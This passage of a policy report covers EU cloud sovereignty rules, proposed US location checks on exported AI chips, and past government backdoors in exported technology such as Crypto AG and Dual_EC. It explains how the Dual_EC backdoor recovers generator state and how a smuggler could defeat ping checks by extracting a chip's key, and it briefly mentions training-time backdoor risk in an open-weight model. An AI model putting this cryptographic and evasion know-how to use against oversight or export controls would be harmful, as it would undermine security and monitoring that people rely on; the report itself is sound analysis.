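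Lawyers disagree about how easily the big American companies can meet level 2. Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, expects that their existing services will probably satisfy the first two levels. Propp thinks level 2 is deliberately difficult for them, because they must obey American orders yet show that those orders cannot reach their European customers. He adds that even level 1 may conflict with US rules on reporting software flaws to the government. The wording of level 2 favours Propp's reading, because the provider must demonstrate that foreign access "is prevented", which is more than a promise to fight orders in court. In practice, the outcome will depend on whether auditors accept encryption and separate European management as proof. The commercial stakes are high because level 2 would cover about twice as many contracts as levels 3 and 4 together.

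### From local data to local technology

The four levels correspond roughly to four ideas of sovereignty that buyers often confuse. The mildest requires only that data be stored locally. Files on a server in Frankfurt come under German law, but the operator can still access them from Seattle. Local operation also requires that staff in the region do the daily work. Amazon opened a separate European cloud on this model in Germany in 2026, under an American parent company. The European Commission argues that tailored services of this kind leave the core problem unsolved, because foreign law still applies to the provider.

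A locally owned supplier has no foreign parent company. Since 2022, France has required local ownership for its strictest cloud security label, SecNumCloud, which limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. A locally owned company can still sell foreign technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France. Google cannot give orders to S3NS's staff, but S3NS depends on Google for new versions of the software. If an American order ended those updates, the service could continue for a time but would become outdated, as would an AI model that no longer received updates.

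Only local technology would remove that dependence, and few countries could afford it for a whole AI system. Even the Commission's version is regional. A Danish ministry that buys from a French company still uses a foreign supplier, but the draft law treats that supplier as domestic because both countries accept EU law and the same EU court. The Commission therefore also relies on allies, but unlike Washington, it trusts only those with whom it shares binding law and a court that can enforce it, which is a stricter test than membership of Pax Silica.

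Some supporters of sovereignty think the draft is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future, Irion (2026) argues that the draft is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build an open European alternative. On this view, the draft calls dependence a question of sovereignty but treats it as an information security risk to be managed case by case. The Commission's own estimates support this criticism, because if 70% of contracts need only level 1, most public bodies could stay with the American companies they use today.

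### Splitting dependence between suppliers

A country that cannot replace its foreign suppliers can at least avoid relying on only one. The draft law tells governments to consider using several vendors or clouds when they assess their risks, which WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) presents as a way to avoid lock-in.

Using a second supplier makes a government less likely to lose service but more likely to have its data exposed, unless it divides the data between the suppliers or encrypts it. Suppose a government keeps the same files with two suppliers, and each has an independent 5% chance of receiving an order to cut the government off. The chance of losing both is 0.25%. But if each also has a 5% chance of receiving an order to hand over the files, the chance that at least one does so is almost 10%. These figures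 assume that the orders are independent, which may not be true of two suppliers from the same country. Two American cloud providers would protect a ministry against a technical failure at one of them, but a single order from Washington could stop both.

Real protection against a supplier state requires suppliers from different states, and Malaysia's experience suggests how hard that can be. In May 2025 its deputy communications minister announced a national AI system that would run on 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips. The Malaysian company YTL was already building an AI data centre with Nvidia chips, so the country would have had independent Chinese and American sources. But the minister's office withdrew her statement within about a day. The US government had warned the week before the announcement that using Ascend chips could breach its export rules. Whatever the reason for the withdrawal, a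 supplier state can evidently make it risky for a customer to buy from its rival as well.

Splitting supply among foreign sources is easier for AI models. Singapore's national AI programme built earlier versions of Sea-Lion, its Southeast Asian language model, on open-weight models from American companies. In 2025 it released a version based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. This gave the programme a second source of models that no publisher can withdraw, but also the risk of a backdoor planted during training.

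Survey evidence on what buyers want is thin. In 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed about 240 IT leaders in Western Europe, and 61% expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local or regional cloud providers. The European Commission's consultation on the draft law, held between April and July 2025, received 436 responses, 243 of them to a questionnaire. People with a stake in the outcome are the most likely to respond, so the consultation cannot show what buyers in general want. Buyers' stated plans may also differ from their purchases. Europe spends €264 billion a year on proprietary American IT, according to an EU strategy paper quoted by Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's technology blog.

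### Cost, protectionism and weaker providers

European alternatives may cost more or do less. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) describes them as growing but still a fraction of the American companies' size. France, the keenest advocate of sovereignty, ran into this problem with its Health Data Hub, which stores French residents' health records. As late as 2023, the French data protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft could run it, although France has since decided to move it to a French company. Inside Global Tech warns that the transition could also lead public bodies to put off moving to the cloud until governments have finished their risk assessments.

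The Commission replies that faster procurement and lower running costs will offset the expense for public authorities, but this is still a forecast. It can also point to the exceptions for cases where the cost is disproportionate or no alternative exists. But those exceptions weaken the security case, because the services most likely to qualify are those for which Europe has no substitute, where an American order would do the most damage.

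American industry calls the plan protectionist. CCIA's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) makes this complaint, and technology associations from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have asked member states to revise the proposal. Propp points out that foreign companies can qualify for the highest tier of FedRAMP, the US government's system for approving cloud services, whereas no foreign-controlled company could reach Europe's level 4.

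Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the draft more sympathetically, as matching requirements to risk instead of excluding foreign providers. That description fits levels 1 and 2 well. The Commission also relies on an exception in world trade rules that allows limits on public purchasing to protect public order.

But the text has commercial aims as well as security ones. One stated objective is a larger market share for European providers by 2035. To win approval for level 3, a foreign country must open its cloud market and public contracts to European companies, neither of which makes data safer. Bids for contracts for innovative cloud and AI services would also earn credit for European technology, although Inside Global Tech puts the suggested maximum at 15 points out of 120.

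Even so, the protected market may be too small to create strong rivals. The French cloud company OVHcloud has estimated that European providers need 15% of public-sector purchasing to be closed to foreign competition if they are to grow large enough to compete. The Commission estimates that levels 3 and 4 together would cover at most about 11% of contracts. Those contracts could make up a larger or smaller share of spending, because defence contracts are not typical in size.

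A smaller provider may also have weaker security or fewer backup sites. When fire destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg in 2021, some customers permanently lost data. Large providers can have serious security failures too. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email, and an official US review found that Microsoft could have prevented the breach.

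The draft law tries to address the problem with certificates. Levels 2 and 3 require at least a "substantial" European cybersecurity certificate, and level 4 requires a "high" one. The EU has not yet adopted the certification scheme for cloud services, so countries would have to rely on national schemes until it does. At level 1, every member state would automatically accept small and medium-sized companies' own statements of conformity. The smaller providers that worry critics could therefore serve most of the public sector without an independent audit.

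### Sovereign clouds on foreign chips

The annexes to the draft law exclude hardware from the assurance levels. A European-owned cloud could reach level 4 with processors designed in California and made in Taiwan, and no auditor would have to examine the chips for a hardware trojan. On vendor control, supporters can reasonably answer that chips a customer already owns should keep working if the maker ends support, so removing the foreign cloud operator first would deal with the more immediate danger. But that would not prevent hidden access through the chips, and owners would still need foreign suppliers for repairs, replacements and expansion.

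The software that comes with the chips raises a further problem. The European Commission's annexes use the definition of software in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers computer code in general. Read literally, that would include the firmware and drivers that make an AI chip usable. Level 4, the strictest level, requires a provider to show that no foreign company controls how its software develops, and Nvidia controls its own drivers. If regulators treat such code as part of the excluded hardware, an American company would still be able to change an important layer of Europe's most sensitive systems. Otherwise, Level 4 would rule out most of today's leading AI chips.

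In the long term, the Commission plans to fund European AI servers and processors through the draft law's research programme and a parallel revision of the EU Chips Act. Until enough of these are available, European clouds will depend on American export policy remaining favourable, even if Europeans own and run them.

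## The dispute over location checks in exported AI chips

Even a cloud owned and run by Europeans would use American AI chips. The US Congress may soon require location checks on exported chips, which would be a way for the supplier state to verify the buyer. Nvidia and the US chip industry argue that built-in controls would make chips less secure and customers less willing to buy them. Supporters of the checks say a company can check a chip's location without a backdoor. China's internet regulator suspects that Nvidia's chips can already be tracked and shut down.

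The checks are meant to catch smugglers. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smuggling was happening, as Caro (2026) recounts in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after export, according to a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* US agents have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's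 Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but a device in a crate can't track the servers after someone unpacks them.

### How a ping locates a chip

The leading proposal is ping-based location verification. A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how quickly it answers. The check has five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but cannot produce it.
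2. A landmark server, whose own location is known, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm that the right chip answered.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, since the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

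A chip can delay its reply to appear farther away than it is, but it cannot reply faster than the signal travels. A cautious regulator would allow for a smuggler using radio links, which carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Even at that speed, a chip that replies to a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km, because the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

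A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in Shenzhen, or it may be in Singapore on a congested network. A very fast reply to a server in Hong Kong would show that the chip is near there, but a smuggler could delay replies to that server. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near an approved site, but a careful smuggler can prevent it from proving that the chip is in China. A failed check still gives investigators a reason to look further.

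The precision of a location check depends on how close the servers are to the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, claims an accuracy of about 50 miles in *The Chip Security Act*, its defence of the bill of that name. At fibre speed, 50 miles (80 km) corresponds to a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds. That accuracy would require a landmark server close to every large data centre, and each extra millisecond the chip spent signing its reply would add 100 km to the radius. A former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* expects the checks to identify only the country. This would usually be enough in Singapore, but Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

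The method works only if the secret key stays in the chip. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond in its place. If the computer has to forward each random number to Shenzhen for signing, the round trip adds at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum, and the check fails. But if the smuggler has extracted the key, the computer can sign the number itself and the check passes. The chip's engineering therefore has to protect the key from someone who has physical possession of the chip.

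A successful ping also does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The processor would pass the location check in either case. The ping reveals that a particular chip is switched on, connected and near a certain place, though it does not need to read the chip's data or the work it is doing. If every chip in a defence ministry's cluster were pinged, the operator of the servers sending the pings would see how large the cluster is and when it grows.

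It is uncertain how well this would work in practice. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 think tank paper, found that software-only checks based on delay looked feasible, fairly cheap and harder to fake than GPS. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published by a Georgetown University research centre in September 2026, is more cautious. It rates pings backed by physical inspections as the most robust method available and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that it says the debate has neglected. CSET expects the benefit to come from generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. Someone would have to follow up those leads, and if 1% of a million exported chips missed a check in one month, BIS could face 10,000 cases, most of them probably outages or repairs.

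### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Lawmakers then attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House released the final text of that bill on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text would require companies to track their chips. The House had not voted on the bill as of 9 December, but *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. The controls gained momentum partly from an investigation into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped smuggle Nvidia's products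 to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The clauses described here come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June. Negotiators then had more than five months to change the wording, and a former White House official told Reuters that they softened another chip measure in the same package. The June clauses are therefore a guide to the final law but may not match it.

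The June text requires a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported to a foreign country, but a ping is only one way to comply. The options are:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company based in the United States, its subsidiary or another body that the Commerce Department considers reliable;
- pings from a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware;
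- any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

The Commerce Department decides which of these checks to require, and it may set different rules for different regions and companies. It could demand pings in one country and accept yearly inventories in another. The rules would cover AI chips for data centres but not ordinary central processors, most network switch chips or anything used inside the United States.

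| Step in the June text | Deadline after enactment | Date if signed in mid-December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which checks it plans to propose | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce publishes draft rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules; exported chips need an approved check | One year | December 2027 |
| First review of whether to strengthen the checks | Two years | December 2028 |
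| Commerce may require stronger checks after that review | Two more years | As late as December 2030 |

The bill now has a slower timetable and looser requirements than it did in 2025. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the March 2026 committee version with the original. The original gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first checks and said that it "shall" require stronger ones where appropriate, while the newer version says that it "may". Rehman, a blogger without legal training, also points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler could have time to bring chips back before the inspectors came. Commerce could close that gap in its rules.

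Supporters and opponents both care most about the clause on kill switches. In the June text, it says that nothing in the section may be read as *directing* Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area.) This is weaker than the explicit ban that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes, because it doesn't forbid Nvidia from building a kill switch or limit Commerce's other export control powers. It does give Nvidia a strong argument if officials ever claim that this law obliges them to demand one. A similar clause says that the law does not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

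### The industry's case

Nvidia argued in an August 2025 statement that any deliberate means of control creates a single point of failure that criminals and hostile states will try to use. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and companies hurried to remove them, and Nvidia asked why anyone would add a weakness on purpose. The company rejected the comparison with a smartphone's "find my phone" feature because the owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it.

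This is a good argument against a kill switch wired into a chip, but it applies less well to a software ping, which engineers could repair or withdraw if it proved unsafe. A ping would still carry security risks, because code that answers outside messages can contain vulnerabilities and a database showing where the world's AI chips are would attract spies. The June text acknowledges the first risk by directing Commerce to examine whether stronger checks would introduce new vulnerabilities.

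In the supporters' reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Nvidia's phrase was "optional software features", and a check that US law requires is not optional. The fund also claims that the owner would control the software, but this would include smugglers who own chips. If owners can turn the software off, smugglers will do so, and regulators will learn only that a chip has stopped responding. Preventing owners from turning it off would take away some of their control over their machines.

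The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Other trade associations want proof that the method works at global scale before it becomes law. The fund calls this a trap, since nobody can prove a system at global scale without deploying it. A trial in a few countries would be one way to avoid this. CSET recommends a similar approach, in which companies would first use whichever method they preferred and BIS would choose one or more after a testing period.

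Nvidia may be less doubtful about location checks in private. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that company representatives had responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which relays the interview, notes that this is one lawmaker's account. Foster said Nvidia never put anything in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the remark goes further than anything Nvidia has made public. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as having already called software-based checks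 "technically feasible to develop".

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in. *Nvidia testing location-tracking software to curb AI chip smuggling* (ARY News, 2025) reported that the software estimates location from delays between servers, that customers could choose whether to use it, and that Nvidia would offer it first for its Blackwell chips. Google already tracks its own AI chips across its data centres for security reasons, according to TrendForce. These examples show that owners can locate their own chips, but not that the technology works against an owner who is trying to hide them, which is the case the bill is meant for. When MIT Technology Review asked in October 2026 whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia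 did not answer directly and said that the amount of diversion was "insignificant".

### China's allegations about the H20

Nvidia published its statement in English and Chinese, days after China's internet regulator summoned the company. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued the summons on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. It told Nvidia to explain the chip's alleged backdoor risks and submit documents. Taipei Times (2025) linked the summons to Chinese concern about US proposals to put tracking functions in exported chips.

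The regulator published no technical evidence, such as a suspicious circuit or piece of code, or an unexplained message from an H20. In its notice, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that unnamed American AI experts had described tracking and remote shutdown technology for Nvidia's chips as mature. The experts' reported remark, if accurate, would show that engineers could build such technology, but not that Nvidia had built it into this chip.

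The dispute ended with a collapse in H20 sales and no public finding for or against the chip. In August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia told some suppliers to pause work on it. H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, before the US government restricted them. In the quarter to October, when sales were legal again, they were about $50 million, which Nvidia blamed on geopolitics and Chinese competition.

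For Nvidia, this supports the argument about trust, because Congress had only proposed location checks and Beijing was already using the proposal against American chips. But Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and might have found another reason to discourage them from buying the H20. Its criticism has continued. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports Beijing's July response to the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill. An allied government would have different motives, so China's reaction is weak evidence of how allies would respond.

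### How far the Clipper Chip fits

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the White House announced in 1993. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting police with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. During a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with a warrant could obtain the two halves, decrypt the block and use the call's key to decrypt the conversation.

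In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the design. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, to verify that the extra block was genuine. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call would still be encrypted, but the block would be useless to investigators. Few customers wanted the chip anyway, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

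Clipper gave the government a way to read private conversations, whereas a location check reveals roughly where a chip is. Clipper also needed special hardware. However, it was officially voluntary, while the Chip Security Act would be compulsory for exports. Clipper's encryption method was secret, but the government announced that it would have access to conversations. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's contrast between the bill's openness and a "classified government program" therefore applies only to the encryption method. As this report uses the terms, Clipper was closer to open control than to a backdoor, and buyers still rejected it.

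The flaw Blaze found let the Clipper chip's own users escape surveillance, so it is weak support for Nvidia's argument that built-in access invites intruders. It is a better warning to the bill's supporters, because a location check would also have to withstand the device's owner, who has unlimited time with it and wants the check to fail unnoticed. The Clipper comparison does help Nvidia's case on exports. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt, and some may feel similarly about a processor that reports to an American list. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also questions whether such measures would preserve global trust in US technology.

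### Could a location check lead to a kill switch?

A ping cannot disable a chip. The server sends a request, and the chip replies and keeps working whatever the reply shows. To turn this into a kill switch, someone would have to add code that stops the chip when it receives a command or fails to receive permission.

Nvidia could probably deliver such code already. It signs the firmware for its chips, and an update could in principle make a chip demand a valid licence before starting. The location check would add little to the company's technical power over a customer that installs its updates. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes existing methods that can restrict where a chip is used and show where it was shipped. According to TrendForce, blocking unlicensed chips would still be harder than tracking them.

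The larger change would be for owners that now cut their clusters off from outside networks and decline updates. If Commerce required pings, they would have to keep a connection open and the checking software up to date, or persuade Commerce to accept audits. The June text would also let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. A government that wanted to disable one country's chips would then have the list, the connection and the approved software, and would lack only the code to disable the chips and the legal power to use it.

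Some politicians want the power to disable chips. Before the bill appeared in 2025, Foster planned rules to stop chips from booting if they were not properly licensed, Reuters reported. The June text has no such rule, but in November 2026 he said that he would introduce stricter legislation the following year, requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate and the licence to be verified before a chip could connect. A chip that loses contact may prompt an inquiry under a ping system, but it may stop working under a licence system. A broken cable or a failed server could then halt an ally's computers even if nobody had decided to punish that ally.

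Nvidia's objection therefore doesn't describe pings well, but it is more convincing as a prediction about politics. For that prediction to come true, Congress would have to pass a further law or Commerce would have to use some other power, and buyers would probably hear about the change before it took effect. They could then protest or refuse new software, but they would have fewer options if they already relied on chips that must stay connected.

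### What allied buyers would have to accept

The June text applies to exports to every foreign country, so it would cover Japan and Germany as well as places with a known smuggling problem. Commerce could set lighter requirements for close allies but wouldn't have to. The requirements would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A buyer that kept its existing chips would seem to be outside the first round of rules, but one that passed them to another company in the same country might not be.

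The US government could also obtain information about allied buyers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text gives officials more access. Commerce could require anyone involved in a chip's design, sale, distribution or physical security to supply information for its record, and could demand a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. However, Commerce would have to explain how the rules would work in countries with their own data protection or data localisation laws, and be flexible where those laws require it.

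The choice of method could favour American cloud companies. An American company could vouch for the chips in its own foreign data centres by certifying that it keeps continuous control over their operation, repair and disposal. A locally owned provider would need the US Commerce Department to recognise it as reliable, or have to accept audits or pings. A European company aiming for level 3 of the EU's draft cloud law could hardly hand that control to an American partner, because level 3 is meant to keep foreign companies from controlling the service.

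Buyers might get looser export rules in return. Supporters argue that if Washington can check where chips are, it will not have to block sales to whole regions. Under the June text, Commerce would have to consider loosening export rules for countries that receive chips with these checks. Any such recommendation would come later, while the duty to verify would start within a year. The provision for waiving the rules protects American competitiveness but does not mention burdens on foreign customers.

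If the defence ministry with 10,000 AI servers keeps its cluster disconnected, the servers cannot answer pings, so it would have to admit auditors to a secret site. The audits could be small. At eight chips per server, the ministry has 80,000 chips, and if 1% were missing, an inspector who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the ministry chooses pings instead, it could ask for published code, so its own engineers can check what the software does, and for landmark servers run by someone other than Nvidia or the US government. CSET recommends a trusted third party for that job to avoid conflicts of interest, but BIS would certify it, so an ally that wanted a say in the choice would have to negotiate for one.

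## Have governments used exported technology for hidden access?

Governments have used exported technology to gain secret access, whereas the location checks in the defence bill would be public. The best-proved cases of secret access are mostly American, and the targets in one of them included US allies. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a backdoor in an AI chip, and China gave no technical evidence for its allegations about the H20.

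| Case and alleged culprit | Proof | Layer | Allies among the targets? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG cipher machines (CIA and West German intelligence) | A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed it | Encryption method | Yes, including Italy and Greece | 1970 to about 2018, after earlier deals |
| Network equipment altered in transit (NSA) | The NSA's own leaked article | Servers and routers | Unclear; the one buyer identified was Syrian | Under way by 2010; end unknown |
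| Dual_EC random number generator (NSA) | Weakness proved; intent strongly suspected | Encryption software | Potentially anyone who used it | From 2006 until users dropped it, mostly after 2013 |
| Juniper firewalls (unidentified intruders) | Altered code proved; culprit disputed | Firewall software | Potentially any customer | 2012 to 2015 |
| Trackers in AI server shipments (US authorities) | Anonymous sources | Packaging and servers | Unclear | Reported in 2025 |
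| African Union headquarters (China) | Anonymous sources; China denies it | Servers in the building | Yes, China's African partners | 2012 to 2017 |
| Supermicro server boards (China) | Anonymous sources; the companies deny it | Server board | None named | Discovered in 2015, on this account |

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to armies and foreign ministries around the world. From the 1950s its founder, Boris Hagelin, had an unwritten understanding with American codebreakers about which customers could have his strongest machines. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in equal shares for 25 million Swiss francs, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The BND left in 1993. The CIA continued as sole owner until about 2018, according to The Black Vault's *Crypto AG*.

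The backdoor was in the cipher's mathematics. An electronic cipher machine mixes each message with a long stream of bits that outsiders should be unable to predict. NSA cryptologist Peter Jenks found a way to design the circuit that produces this stream so that its output looked random but the NSA could break it. The NSA then designed the logic for the company's first electronic machine, the H-460. The CIA and NSA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals to give different customers different ideas of how to use a machine securely.

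Few employees knew any of this, so an engineer could have closed the backdoor by accident. When NSA representatives visited the factory in August 1970, they found engineers making improvements for almost any customer who asked.

Allies had some protection at first. Under a 1960 contract with the CIA, Hagelin could sell any machine to a NATO country. But *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) lists only Germany, Sweden and Switzerland as immune during the years of joint ownership, and names Italy and Greece, both NATO members, among the targets. The Italian army ordered 280 H-460s as soon as the company announced the machine, though it returned the first 82 because they worked badly. Even the BND may eventually have lost access. Its sources said the CIA changed the algorithms after 1993 so that the Germans could no longer read the traffic, but CIA records contradict this.

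The National Security Archive's *CIA's Minerva Secret* (2020) shows that other customers included the South American dictatorships of Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their opponents. The dictatorships had bought from a company in a neutral country and did not know that the CIA owned it.

Suspicions about Crypto AG arose decades before they were proved. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation, says the company's former head of research went to the federal police in 1977. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the firm and ordered weaknesses in machines for export. The army's signals office wanted to examine an exported machine but could not get one until 1982, from a neighbouring state. A year later it had found only that the circuit did not match the user documentation, and it could neither prove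 nor rule out tampering.

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing of the operation, and held him for nine months on suspicion of espionage. His complaints to the press after his release led to a second police inquiry. Officers questioned him and 20 other people, of whom only two could describe any alleged tampering, and could trace the company's ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, but it told the police it had no sign of this. It was collecting technical details so that it could read the weak machines' traffic itself, and it later did so with American consent.

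German, American and Swiss journalists published the story in February 2020, using an internal CIA history and German papers. GPDel obtained the history and had no doubt that it was authentic. Swissinfo reported that Bernd Schmidbauer, a former minister in the German chancellery, also confirmed the operation.

### Equipment altered on its way to the customer

The NSA has also tampered with products after they left the factory. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in the agency's internal newsletter, describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to targets around the world and took them to a secret location. There they installed "beacon implants", which contact the agency once the equipment is running, then repackaged the devices and sent them on.

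One beacon called back after several months and gave the NSA a way to explore the customer's network, according to a passage quoted in ITPro's *NSA intercepted international shipments of computer hardware*. A less redacted copy of the quoted article, published in 2015, identified the customer as Syria's state telecoms company.

The public learned of the practice because Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied the NSA's files. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an article with a photograph of workers handling a box with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* describes the company's protest. Cisco reviewed the leaked document and found no specific products, implant techniques or new vulnerabilities in it. Its customers therefore knew that someone might have opened their routers, but not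 which routers or what to look for.

Neither an honest manufacturer nor a Chinese brand protects a buyer from tampering during delivery. R&D World relayed a report in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that the NSA exploited weaknesses in both Cisco and Huawei products, and could ask the FBI and CIA to help divert a target's computer order. Buyers can protect themselves by controlling the delivery route and comparing each device with what the maker shipped.

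### Dual_EC and the Juniper firewalls

Two computers that set up a private connection choose secret numbers and turn them into an encryption key. An eavesdropper who can predict the numbers can compute the key and read everything they send, however strong the encryption is. Most computers get these numbers from a random number generator, a program that keeps a secret value called its state. At each step, the generator uses its state to produce an output and a new state. If the generator is sound, nobody can work out the state from its output.

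Dual_EC, a random number generator that the NSA promoted, uses two published constants, P and Q, both points on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. If the current state is *s*, the generator takes its output from *s*Q and its next state from *s*P.

Suppose the person who chose the constants picked Q first and made P by multiplying Q by a secret number *d*, so that P = *d*Q. That person can read the generator's future:

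1. Many connections begin with a random number sent openly. The designer copies it and recovers the point *s*Q. The generator trims 16 bits from each output, so the designer has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer does quickly.
2. The designer multiplies this point by *d*. Since *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P, the result gives the generator's next state.
3. From that state the designer computes the later outputs, including the secret numbers behind the encryption key.

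Anyone without *d* sees only numbers that look random.

NIST included the random number generator Dual_EC in a 2006 standard, with constants supplied by the NSA. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could hold a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output, though they could not tell whether anyone did. In 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's files described an NSA effort to control the standard. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it from the standard. Reuters also reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the American security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

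The NSA has never explained how it chose the constants, and nobody outside the agency has produced *d*. The agency's research director called its continued support for Dual_EC after 2007 "regrettable", which is not an admission of a backdoor. Still, an innocent explanation is difficult to believe, because a codebreaking agency promoted an unusually slow generator whose constants could hide a master key.

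Juniper, an American company, added Dual_EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. It chose its own Q and said that a second generator would scramble the output, but because of a programming error the second generator never ran. In 2012 intruders got into Juniper's code and replaced its Q with one of their own. They presumably knew the matching secret number, which would have let them read traffic that customers sent through the firewalls' encrypted connections. Juniper discovered the change in a code review and disclosed it in December 2015, along with a hidden password that let intruders log in as administrators. Academic researchers later put their own Q into a Juniper firewall and decrypted its traffic, confirming that the method worked.

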